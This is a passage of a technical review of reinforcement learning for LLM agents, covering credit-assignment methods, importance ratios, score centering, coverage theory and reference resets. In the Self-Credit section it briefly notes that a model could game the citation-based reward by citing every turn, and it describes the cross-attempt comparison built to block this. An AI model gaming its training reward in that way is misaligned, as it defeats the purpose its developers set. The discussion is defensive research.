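Without the adjustment within turns, the score fell to 41.8%, less than a point above PPO. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore depended on distinguishing tokens within a turn, where the critic's estimates varied least. This is unexpected given the measurement that motivated the method. Variation in a critic's estimates may be a poor guide to which distinctions help training. Each setting was run only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

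Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, arrived at nearly the same formula, which adds token scores centered within the turn to the turn's credit. They also found that it worked better than turn credit or token credit alone. Keeping only the first 2 of the critic's 28 layers cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on a simulation of household chores and 91% on a simulated shopping site, and the agents' success rates went up.

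### Credit without a critic

If the correct answer is known during training, a method can measure the agent's progress toward it. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep a frozen copy of the model from before training. After each tool result, they compute the average per-token log-probability that this copy assigns to the correct answer, given everything the agent has seen so far. A search that turns up the right document should make the answer more probable.

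TRACE turns the log-probability of the answer into a gap d, which is large when the answer is improbable and shrinks as evidence comes in. The credit for a turn is log(d before / d after). If the gap goes from 4 to 2, stays at 2 after a redundant search, and then falls to 1, the credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69. Adding more redundant searches would not change the total, which is log 4.

A search may return only links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, giving later turns less weight. This makes the protection against padding inexact. With a much longer look-ahead, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 28.9%, below GRPO's 30.0%.

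*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being trained to decide which turns deserve credit. When the agent's context gets too long, the model writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that held important evidence. If the attempt succeeds, the cited turns get a larger advantage.

A model could game this by citing every turn. Self-Credit therefore compares cited turns across attempts at the same question, matching searches that returned similar documents. A turn gets an extra boost if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed attempt does. It gets no boost if both successful and failed attempts cite it. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful attempt does, training penalizes it more heavily.

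| | TRACE | Self-Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Probability of the correct answer under a frozen model | Citations in the agent's own summaries, compared across attempts |
| Additional cost | Running the frozen model on each attempt | Writing citations and matching similar turns |
| Useful turn in a failed attempt | Usually a smaller penalty | The full penalty |
| Question on which every attempt fails | Some learning from the turns | No learning |
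| Reported gain | Average of four benchmarks, against GRPO: 29.5 to 34.0 (4B model), 32.5 to 38.1 (30B) | BrowseComp-Plus, against the best rival: 32.1 to 40.6 (8B), 41.4 to 47.0 (32B) |

Neither TRACE nor Self-Credit scores the failed search attempt quite as the value differences do. TRACE adds its turn credit, with a weight of 0.2, to GRPO's advantage. This adds about 0.14 for a turn that halves the gap, so, ignoring the look-ahead, that turn's score in the failed attempt rises from −0.58 to −0.44. Self-Credit multiplies GRPO's advantage by a positive number, so negative scores stay negative and zeros stay zero.

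Yin and colleagues' ablations suggest that much of the improvement comes from the comparison across attempts. Without it, the 8B model's score dropped from 40.6% to 28.9%. When they kept the comparison but cited turns at random, the model scored 32.5%. Their BrowseComp-Plus test has only 83 questions, so the 8.5-point lead over the best rival amounts to about seven questions, though they averaged over three runs. Most of TRACE's comparisons rest on single runs. TRACE also needs a short correct answer, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of one particular multi-file patch may be a poor measure of a coding agent's progress.

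The gains in the table come from different models, baselines and tests, so they don't show which method is better. Even with the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GRPO scored 30.0% on BrowseComp-Plus in Tao and colleagues' experiments and 39.3% in Ren and colleagues'. That gap is larger than the improvement over GRPO that either paper reports with this model on this benchmark.

A plain final reward can also work better than these papers imply. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. Before RL, they trained the models on worked examples that averaged about nine tool calls. With standard GRPO and a reward only for a fully correct plan, their 7B model improved from 19.7% to 60.9%. With added rewards for partly correct plans, it reached 62.8%, but on 1,000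 test tasks that difference could be chance. They report that smaller models have more trouble with credit assignment and benefit from a reward that starts out generous and becomes strict. The earlier training probably helped too, since GRPO needs some successful attempts to learn from.

### How far should one update go?

An advantage describes the policy that produced the attempt. As training changes the policy, the advantage becomes less accurate, and so does any average over the old attempts. *Importance sampling* corrects the averages. It multiplies each action's contribution by an *importance ratio*:

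ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

π is the policy in training and μ is the policy that produced the data. If an action had a probability of 0.2 and now has 0.3, its ratio is 1.5. The new policy would take it one and a half times as often, so each recorded instance counts one and a half times. For a complete attempt, the ratio is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. The environment's own probabilities cancel here too, as the documentation of the training library verl shows.

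PPO also uses the ratio as a brake. Its objective for one action is the smaller of two numbers:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, this data gives no further incentive to make an action with a positive advantage more likely once its ratio passes 1.2, or to make one with a negative advantage less likely once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping doesn't block the correction when the policy has moved in the wrong direction, for example by making a good action less likely.

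PPO usually compares the new and old policies' probabilities token by token, whereas MPO uses the ratio for the complete turn. That ratio can grow quickly. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the turn becomes about 7.3 times as likely (1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAPO* that clipping then affects long turns much more often than short ones. They scale the ratio down according to the square root of the turn's length, although it then no longer corrects the average exactly. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the unscaled turn ratio still did better than separate token ratios, by 2.4 points on BrowseComp-Plus with the 4B model.

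Ren and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the agent. For an agent with T + 1 turns,

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ S − 2 · A_max · T(T + 1) · α²

J is the expected reward, π the old policy and π′ the new one. S is the improvement predicted from the old policy's advantages, and A_max is the largest possible size of an advantage. α measures how much the policy has changed. It is the largest difference, at the start of any turn, between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of complete outputs. The formula subtracts a penalty because a changed policy reaches situations that the old data doesn't represent well.

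For 10 turns and advantages of at most 1, the penalty is 2 · 9 · 10 · α², or 180α², where α is the change in the policy at each turn. If α is 0.01, the penalty is 0.018, so the bound guarantees an improvement when the predicted gain is more than 1.8 percentage points of success. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 1.8. No agent can gain more than 1 when rewards run from 0 to 1, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement. A change of 0.1 isn't large for a whole turn, since shifting each token's probabilities by 0.0005 over 200 tokens can be enough to produce it.

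The bound explains why small updates are safer. Halving a small change roughly halves the predicted gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Token-level ratios add another penalty that grows with the length of the turns. Ren and colleagues give this as their theoretical argument for turn-level ratios. However, the extra penalty only weakens the guarantee for token-level ratios, which could still do better in practice.

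### Old policies and mismatched software

So far the old policy has been only an update or so behind. In large systems it can be much further behind, because attempts take very different amounts of time. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that a coding agent may finish one task in minutes and another in hours or days. If training waited for the slowest attempt in each batch, thousands of expensive chips would sit idle.

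In *asynchronous* training, some chips generate attempts while others update the weights. The system periodically copies the new weights to the chips that generate. By the time an attempt finishes, the policy being trained may be several updates ahead of the one that began the attempt. A single attempt may also contain turns from several versions of the model. RL theorists call such data *off-policy* because it comes from a different policy than the one being trained.

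The data can be off-policy even when the weights are identical. Most systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result because of rounding. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format: (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down to 2. Over billions of operations, small errors like this change the probabilities of tokens. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

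Small mismatches between the two programs can ruin a run. *IsoExec* (2026), from the project behind the widely used text-generation program vLLM, relays results from the AI hosting company Fireworks. In a run with the model GLM-5.2, clipping discarded about 45% of tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. In another run, Fireworks made the two programs agree to the last bit, after which clipping discarded nothing and training remained stable.

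Matching the programs this way takes a lot of engineering work, slows generation, and doesn't fix the mismatch caused by old weights. Many developers therefore leave some mismatch in place and correct for it in the update.

### Capping the ratios

In principle, importance ratios can fully correct the mismatch, whether it comes from old weights or from rounding. But the ratio for a complete attempt is the product of thousands of per-token ratios. If 2,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is over 400 million, and that attempt would outweigh everything else in the batch.

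Li and Liu compare ratios for complete sequences with separate ratios for each token. Sequence ratios are right on average, but their variance can grow exponentially with length. Token ratios vary far less, but they correct only the choice of the next token. They don't account for the fact that the current policy might never have written the text before that token, or would continue differently after it. The resulting error can grow with the square of the length.

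*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) caps the ratios. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 5 is weighted by 2 instead of 5. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposes TIS for the mismatch between the generating and training programs, and reports better training even when the generating program rounds its numbers aggressively to save time. Unlike with PPO's clipping, a token beyond the cap still contributes to the update. But the cap brings back some of the error that the ratios are meant to remove.

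### Removing the drift

Marek and Ryabinin studied the effects of this error. Suppose the next token is either A or B. The training program gives each a probability of 0.5, but the generating program gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. As in the corridor example, one weight controls the choice. The gradient of the log-probability, which statisticians call the *score*, is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

If the reward is always 1, there is nothing to learn. When the two programs match, the average push on the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. With the mismatch it is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so training makes A more likely even though A earns no extra reward. If the generating program always gave A a probability of 0.6, the policy would settle at 0.6 too. But the generating program receives the new weights after each update and again makes A too likely, so the error accumulates. Marek and Ryabinin call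 this *drift*.

*Score centering* subtracts the average score under the generating program's probabilities, which is 0.1 here. The scores become +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, and their average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. If only A earns a reward, the average push is 0.25 with matched programs, 0.30 with the mismatch and no correction, and 0.24 with the mismatch and score centering. Importance ratios would give exactly 0.25, but they can become extreme when a token is rare. Score centering subtracts the same amount whichever token the model picks.

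Subtracting the exact value from the reward would also give 0.24, so a perfect critic would remove the drift as well as assign credit. GRPO's baseline doesn't do this, because it is an average over complete attempts. The expected advantage is above zero halfway through an attempt that is going well, so the drift pulls the policy towards the generating program. After a mistake it is below zero, and the drift pushes the policy away from that program.

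Marek and Ryabinin trained models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters while rounding the generating program's numbers more and more coarsely. With mild rounding, training was stable for 800 steps without correction. As the rounding got coarser, score centering began to outperform TIS and the other methods. When the generating program used old weights, score centering plus importance ratios beat importance ratios alone. They report that they struggled to find natural set-ups with enough mismatch to tell the best methods apart in a few GPU-hours, so these results mainly show what happens when the mismatch is severe.

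Even with score centering, the credit for a turn depends on what the policy that generated the data did afterwards, which is a particular problem for agents. If that policy tended to misread dates, opening the document earned it little credit, and the data will undervalue that turn for a new policy that reads dates correctly. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that score centering can fail when the policy in training moves far from the one that generated the data.

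Their remedy is a penalty on the distance between the two, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / μ(a) )

This is the average logarithm of the importance ratio under the current policy, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. In the two-token example it is about 0.02. (For scale, vLLM gives the KL divergence in the GLM-5.2 run that collapsed as about 0.013.)

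With this penalty and TIS, Bai and colleagues got the best final scores on all six of their agent tasks, which included shopping, games and software engineering. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, the score was 14.3% higher than with score centering alone. They also prove that if each round of training fits its objective accurately enough, repeated rounds produce a policy whose single answer earns nearly as much as the best of several answers from the initial policy. (Other theorists use a similar penalty against coverage collapse, in which a model loses the ability to produce good answers by chance.)

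### Is this engineering or theory?

Lambert has a good case that RL at the largest developers is mostly a matter of engineering, stability and throughput. Developers created the mismatch through engineering choices when they separated generation from training and rounded their numbers to save time. Fireworks rescued its run by making two programs agree, without a new algorithm. Marek and Ryabinin's own results show that a plain policy gradient can work without correction when the mismatch is mild. The nine-point gap between two GRPO baselines also suggests that setup details matter at least as much as the choice of credit method.

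But stability is partly a theoretical problem. Matching the software doesn't update old weights, and developers can avoid using old weights only by leaving chips idle. Score centering came from writing out the expected update and finding a term that should have been zero. It would have been hard to find by trial and error, since drift builds up slowly and it's hard to tell from a collapsing reward what caused it. Two of the four parts of Lambert's lecture cover the mismatch and score centering, and the lecture lists StableReinforce, from the training service Tinker, as an example of industry adoption.

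The theory developers use here is mostly old and fairly simple: temporal differences, importance ratios, and the fact that a policy's average score under its own probabilities is zero. Engineers can use these to identify the error a shortcut introduces and cancel it. RL theory's guarantees have been less useful so far. Ren and colleagues' bound gives a reason to prefer small updates, but at 180 times the squared change, it is too loose to use for choosing their size.

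## When can reinforcement learning improve a pretrained model?

A policy gradient can only reinforce outputs that the model samples, and GRPO provides no learning signal on a task when every attempt fails. RL that rewards only success therefore depends on how often the base model already succeeds.

Theorists measure this by *coverage*, which is how readily a model produces a best response by chance. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define the coverage number as

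C = average over prompts x of 1 / π(Y\*ₓ | x)

Y\*ₓ is the set of responses to x that earn the highest possible reward, and π(Y\*ₓ | x) is the probability that the model produces one of them. One divided by that probability is the expected number of tries needed to get such a response, so a smaller C is better. If the probability is 1/6, it takes six tries on average.

*Best-of-N sampling* uses coverage to get good answers without further training. The model writes N responses, a checker scores them, and the user gets the best one. If each response has a 1/6 chance of being correct, the chance that 20 responses all miss is (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6%. Huang and colleagues also give a general bound, under which the chance of a miss is at most C/N. Here C is 6, so the bound is 6/20, or 30%, which is much looser but holds for any mixture of prompts. Best-of-N has to generate and check N responses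 each time someone uses the model. The hope is that RL can do this extra work once, during training, and produce a model that gets the answer on its first try.

The coverage number C depends heavily on the hardest prompts. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on half of its prompts and once in 1,000 tries on the other half. Its overall success rate is about 25%, but C is (2 + 1,000)/2, or 501.

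Long tasks make coverage worse. If a task has ten required steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts to complete the task. A GRPO group of eight attempts would contain a success less than 1% of the time. If a checker could confirm each step and the model could retry a failed step from the same point, it would need an average of two tries per step, or 20 in total.

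### What exploration can't save

RL theorists have long studied algorithms that explore deliberately, choosing actions for what they might reveal. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether exploration could make up for a weak base model. Their answer depends on whether the goal is to reduce the number of responses that someone has to score or the number that the algorithm has to draw from the model.

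An algorithm can keep the number of scored responses low even when coverage is poor. If reward depends on a few features, the algorithm can learn which ones matter from the scores of some well-chosen responses, and this holds even for responses that nobody has scored. The earlier algorithm XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the training objective, needs on the order of d²/ε² scored responses, where d is the number of features that describe a response and ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one.

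The algorithm still has to find the good responses, and for this Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound. In the worst case, any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling must draw a number on the order of

min( C_cov, e^(R/β) )

C_cov is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the target policy's probability of a response and the base model's. R is the maximum reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. With one prompt, one best response of probability 1/6 and a target policy that nearly always gives that response, C_cov and C are both about 6. With many prompts, C_cov uses the worst case instead of the average used in C. The second term is a cap, because a strong penalty keeps the target policy close to the base model. When R is 1 and β is 0.1, this term is about 22,000.

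Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few scored responses, and its running time grows only polynomially with C_cov. It draws extra samples from the base model to narrow down where to explore. Foster and colleagues also prove that this kind of extra sampling is necessary in their setting. An algorithm that explores only with the policies it is training can't be efficient in both the number of scored responses and running time, even when the base model has good coverage.

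### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study prompts where the base model does little better than guessing. If an answer has 20 tokens with 10 options each, and only one answer is correct, a random guess has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right.

If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a form of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about

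(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, ignoring constants and logarithms. γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. With α at 0.01 and ε at 0.05, the bracket is 100 + 20 = 120. If the base model is guessing at random, the bracket is over 10²⁰. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe the first kind of prompt as within the base model's support and the second as outside it.

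Most real sets of prompts include some that the base model has a reasonable chance of answering correctly and some where it can only guess. Suppose the base model has at least a 1% chance of a correct answer on 95% of prompts and guesses at random on the other 5%. RL can bring the error rate down to 10% with fairly few checks, but getting it below 5% can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. This limit is called the *base model barrier*. The proof covers every algorithm that learns from final rewards and has access to the base model, so a better version of GRPO wouldn't remove the barrier.

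Better pretraining doesn't get around the barrier either, at least in this model. Raising accuracy on the last prompts above random guessing takes about as many worked pretraining examples as training the model to answer those prompts correctly without RL.

Rewards for partial progress avoid this problem. If a checker confirms after each token that the answer is correct so far, the number of checks grows with N × k, which is 200 in the example, instead of kᴺ. In a synthetic experiment, token-by-token rewards improved results on prompts that started with almost no chance of a correct answer, while final rewards did not. Few real tasks have such a checker, though rewarding a coding agent for each extra test it passes is a much coarser version.

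The barrier is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some tasks are this hard. On others, a model may learn things from the prompts it can solve that help with those it can't. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu did find a similar pattern in a real model, Qwen3-8B, on the MATH-500 problems. On most problems, the post-trained model was more likely than its base model to succeed, but on the hardest ones both had an estimated probability of zero. An estimate of zero from a limited number of samples can't rule out a small chance of success.

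### How reward can rise while the best response disappears

Good initial coverage doesn't guarantee that RL will succeed, because the model being trained generates its own data. Huang and colleagues prove that policy gradient training can make a model lose a response that the base model gave one time in six. They call this *coverage collapse*.

The example has one prompt and three kinds of response. The best response earns 1, a near-best response earns 1 − 3ε, and a large number of useless responses (about 1/ε) earn 0. The base model gives the best response with probability 1/6, the near-best with probability 1/3, and a useless one with probability 1/2. Each response has its own weight in the policy, so training on one doesn't interfere with another through shared weights. The gradients are exact, so there is no sampling noise.

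The expected push on each response's weight is its probability times its advantage. With ε at 0.01, the near-best response earns 0.97 and the average reward is 0.49. The push is 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085 for the best response and 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16 for the near-best. The best response has a slightly larger advantage, but the model gives the near-best one twice as often, so the near-best response's weight grows almost twice as fast. The near-best response then becomes even more common, which widens the gap.

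Following these updates in very small steps, without any penalty, gives the probabilities below.

| Average reward | Best response | Near-best response | All useless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.76 | 13.0% | 64.6% | 22.4% |
| 0.92 | 4.1% | 90.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.961 | 0.80% | 98.2% | 0.96% |
| 0.9698 | 0.025% | 99.95% | 0.026% |

The average reward rises steadily and then levels off just below 0.97, which doesn't reveal that the probability of the best response has fallen from one in six to one in 4,000. That probability keeps falling because the near-best response still gains from the few useless responses that remain, and this gain outweighs the best response's advantage of 0.03. It eventually drops below one in ten trillion. Training does reverse the decline in the end, but the push toward the best response is proportional to its tiny probability, so it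 takes an enormous number of updates to have any effect.

The theorem covers any learning rate up to 1/5. If the policy ends up within ε of the best reward and stays there, it must first pass through a policy whose coverage number is at least

e^(1/(4√ε)) / 7

The base model's coverage number is 6 throughout. With ε at 0.001, the bound is about 390 tries, and with ε at 0.0001, it is about 10 billion. The number of updates needed grows at least as fast. With ε at 0.01, the bound is below 2 and guarantees nothing, although the table shows a severe collapse at that value when there is no penalty. Best-of-N would find the best response in six tries on average, whatever ε is.

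The example needs a reward with more than two levels. If the reward were pass or fail, every passing response would be a best response. With a single prompt, the average reward would then equal the probability of giving a best response, so one couldn't rise while the other fell. Graded rewards are common in training agents, however. For instance, Thinking Machines Lab combines tests with a grader's judgment, and under that reward a mediocre approach that passes the tests could be the near-best response.

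### Why a fixed penalty doesn't help, and resets do

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the KL divergence. The theorem holds however strong this penalty is, so the penalty may not protect a response that the base model gives one time in six.

The reason is that the penalty has to be weak for the policy to reach its goal. With strength β, the best achievable policy multiplies each response's probability under the base model by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. The odds of the best response against the near-best start at 1 to 2, so they become

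½ · e^(3ε/β)

Getting within ε of the best reward requires these odds to be at least 2 to 1, so β can be at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 0.02 when ε is 0.01. If the best response then becomes 1,000 times rarer than it was in the base model, the penalty adds the equivalent of only about 0.15 to its reward. The push on its weight is still proportional to its probability, which is now one in 6,000. The penalty therefore doesn't noticeably favor the response until the response has almost disappeared.

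A stronger penalty would prevent the collapse but also stop the policy from improving much. Huang and colleagues solve this by keeping the penalty strong and making the current policy the new reference for the penalty after each round of training, a step called a *reference reset*.

With β at 1, each round solved exactly multiplies the probabilities by e^reward and rescales them. In the same example, with ε at 0.01, this gives:

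| Rounds | Average reward | Best response | Near-best response | All useless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 24.7% | 48.0% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 36.5% | 62.8% | 0.7% |
| 23 | 0.985 | 49.9% | 50.1% | under 0.1% |
| 47 | 0.990 | 67.2% | 32.8% | under 0.1% |

Resetting the reference lets the small improvements accumulate, so the best response becomes more common in every round. With a fixed reference, the policy could never improve beyond the row for round 1.

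Real training solves each round only approximately, and errors can build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its exact solution, the final policy falls short of the best reward by at most β · ln(2C)/T after T rounds. On most prompts, the policy after each round also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. The requirement is very strict. In this example, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 takes 249 rounds, each within a KL divergence of about six billionths of its exact solution. Training can still succeed without meeting this requirement.

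An illustrative run widened the gap between the two good responses to 0.2 and lowered the best response's starting probability to 1/16. The average reward reached 0.99 after 7,364 updates with a fixed reference, 2,911 when the reference was reset every 100 updates, and 520 when it was reset every 10.

Developers were using reference resets before this theory existed. DeepSeek's training procedures include them, and the loss function behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models has the same effect. The penalty that Bai and colleagues added to score centering also uses a moving reference, since it measures distance from the policy that generated the latest data. The theory gives a reason for this practice and suggests changes to it. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round and either omit the penalty or treat it as they would with a fixed reference. Huang and colleagues' analysis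 suggests solving each round more thoroughly under a stronger penalty, though they haven't yet shown that these changes help when training a real language model. In their analysis, clipping in PPO complements the penalty by limiting how much data each round needs, but doesn't replace it.

### Changing the base model's odds

If coverage matters as much as the theory implies, changing it before RL should change the result. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using a film quotation about a box of chocolates as the target response. They trained one copy of each model to produce the line more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three copies with RL, rewarding the exact line. The table shows how often they produced it before and after RL, in 10,000 samples.

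| Model | Chance raised first | Unmodified | Chance lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Models that never produced the line before RL never produced it afterwards. Model size didn't make up for this, since the largest unmodified model learned nothing. The unmodified Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the line about once in 28 tries, made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned it almost perfectly.

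Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit. For the quotation, they based the reward on the number of single-character edits between the response and the target. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition for school students, with another language model awarding credit for five intermediate results.

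| Starting model | Before RL | After RL, final answer only | After RL, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance raised first | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Chance lowered first | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This agrees with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result that intermediate rewards can make up for poor coverage of complete answers. Clay and colleagues go further and conclude that RL with partial credit can teach behaviours with "negligible support" in the base model, but their results don't quite support this, because the unmodified model already solved the problem about once in 26 tries. The model that started at 0% still never gave the correct answer, although its partial credit rose to about 0.6, so it relearned some of the steps.

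Coverage also doesn't explain all of the results, and can't predict on its own how quickly a model will learn. Qwen2-7B learned the quotation from a final reward after starting with a 3.5% chance of success, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 10% on the maths problem after starting at 3.9%. The tasks and models differ in many ways.

### Does RL create new abilities?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the argument is about *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models do better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models match or beat them when k is large. Yuan and colleagues concluded instead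 that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones, and Sun and colleagues reported both kinds of result.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL produces a model that always solves one and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that compares the two models' pass@k at large k. If the trained model's score is close to the base model's or below it, RL has mainly shifted probability between solutions that were already available. If the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same number of attempts, RL has expanded its abilities.

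There is strong evidence that RL mostly improves reliability when rewards are based only on final answers. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, scores that started at zero stayed at zero. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in general. Skills missing after pretraining were hard to add in a short later stage, and full fine-tuning worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. In its 8-billion-parameter models, even the simplest hidden two-step reasoning began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining.

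But "more reliable" can mean very different changes. The simplest is *sharpening*, which uniformly makes likely responses more likely. *Power sampling* does this without training, by raising the probability of each complete response to a power, such as 4, and rescaling. Two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% would then have about 84% and 16%. If RL only sharpened, power sampling should produce about the same gain.

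Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with the base model Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained with GRPO. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain over always choosing the most probable next token. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling helped by 2 to 4 points but remained about 8 to 12 points behind RL.

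A further experiment let the base model write the solution but substituted the RL model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of RL's gain in pass@1. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. At later positions where the models disagreed, using the base model's first choice added much less than using the RL model's.

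The base model could therefore carry out most of the reasoning. What RL added was a small number of choices that the base model would usually not have made, and these changed everything that followed. Solutions with the substitutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's. They also kept more of its variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of problems and the RL model alone 61.4%, so RL had made some solutions harder to reach. (The combination runs both models at every step, so this is a way to study RL and not a cheap replacement for it.)

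Shen and colleagues found a similar mixture in chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied GRPO to puzzles with one correct move at each step. A model received a reward only if it found every correct move.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones. This helps explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell. Sharpening the pretrained model's move probabilities with a single power fitted the changes only moderately well.

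Shen and colleagues describe the newly preferred moves as "nearly absent" before RL. But their threshold is 5%, so a "nearly absent" move could still appear once in 25 tries, which is easily often enough for RL to find it. The result is good evidence against uniform sharpening, but weaker evidence that RL can find moves the model would never have tried.

In their scaling results, the lower a model's prediction error after pretraining, the better it performed after RL. The magnitude of this rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more RL. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths. Pretraining was the better use of a small compute budget, and the optimal share for RL grew with the budget. Their fitted law puts that share at 28% for a chess model with 680 million parameters, far below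 RL's share in training Beam. But the law was fitted to small models and measures compute in arithmetic operations, so it is weak evidence for how a large developer should divide its GPU-hours.

Both sides of the dispute can be right about a task with many steps. If RL raises the success rate on each of ten steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.1% to 35%. A user would see a new ability, though the base model could already do every step. A researcher who gave the base model 10,000 attempts at the task would almost certainly see it succeed too. None of these experiments shows RL with only a final reward producing an answer that the base model had no measurable chance of giving. Developers who want such an answer have to add something else, such as partial credit, worked examples or further pretraining.

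### From single answers to agents

Most of these results concern a model that writes one response and stops.

| Result | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exploration | One response per prompt, with a step-by-step version under extra assumptions | Simplified: softmax policy with fixed features |
| Base model barrier | One answer of fixed length, with one correct version | Simplified: only the final layer learns |
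| Coverage collapse | One response to one prompt | Simplified: a separate weight for each response |
| Full guarantees for reference resets in PPO- and Kimi-style training | One response per prompt | Simplified: softmax policy with fixed features |
| Raising or lowering the starting odds | One quotation or one maths problem | Language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Replacing 4% of tokens | One written solution per attempt | Language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters |
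| Chess puzzles | Several moves, with replies from an opponent | Chess models of up to 1 billion parameters |

The chess puzzles come closest to an agent's task because the model has to respond to an opponent's moves. But those moves come from a stored solution, and one wrong move by the model ends the attempt. Huang and colleagues treat each response as a single choice in a contextual bandit and leave agents to future work.

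Their definition of coverage assumes that the response determines the reward, so extending their theory to agents would take more than allowing longer responses. An agent's reward also depends on what its tools return, and the same commands may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next because a website was down. A definition for agents would have to separate the probability that the model chooses good actions from the probability that those actions succeed.

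Agents also differ in how they can recover from mistakes. The figure of 1,024 tries applies only if one wrong step ruins the attempt. A coding agent that runs its tests after every edit can often undo a bad edit and try again within the same trajectory, so its coverage may be much better than the product of its step-by-step success rates. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file can't undo that action. Foster and colleagues' step-by-step result requires returning to earlier points in a response, which is trivial for text but not for an agent's environment.

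## Can an LLM agent explore and learn without changing its weights?

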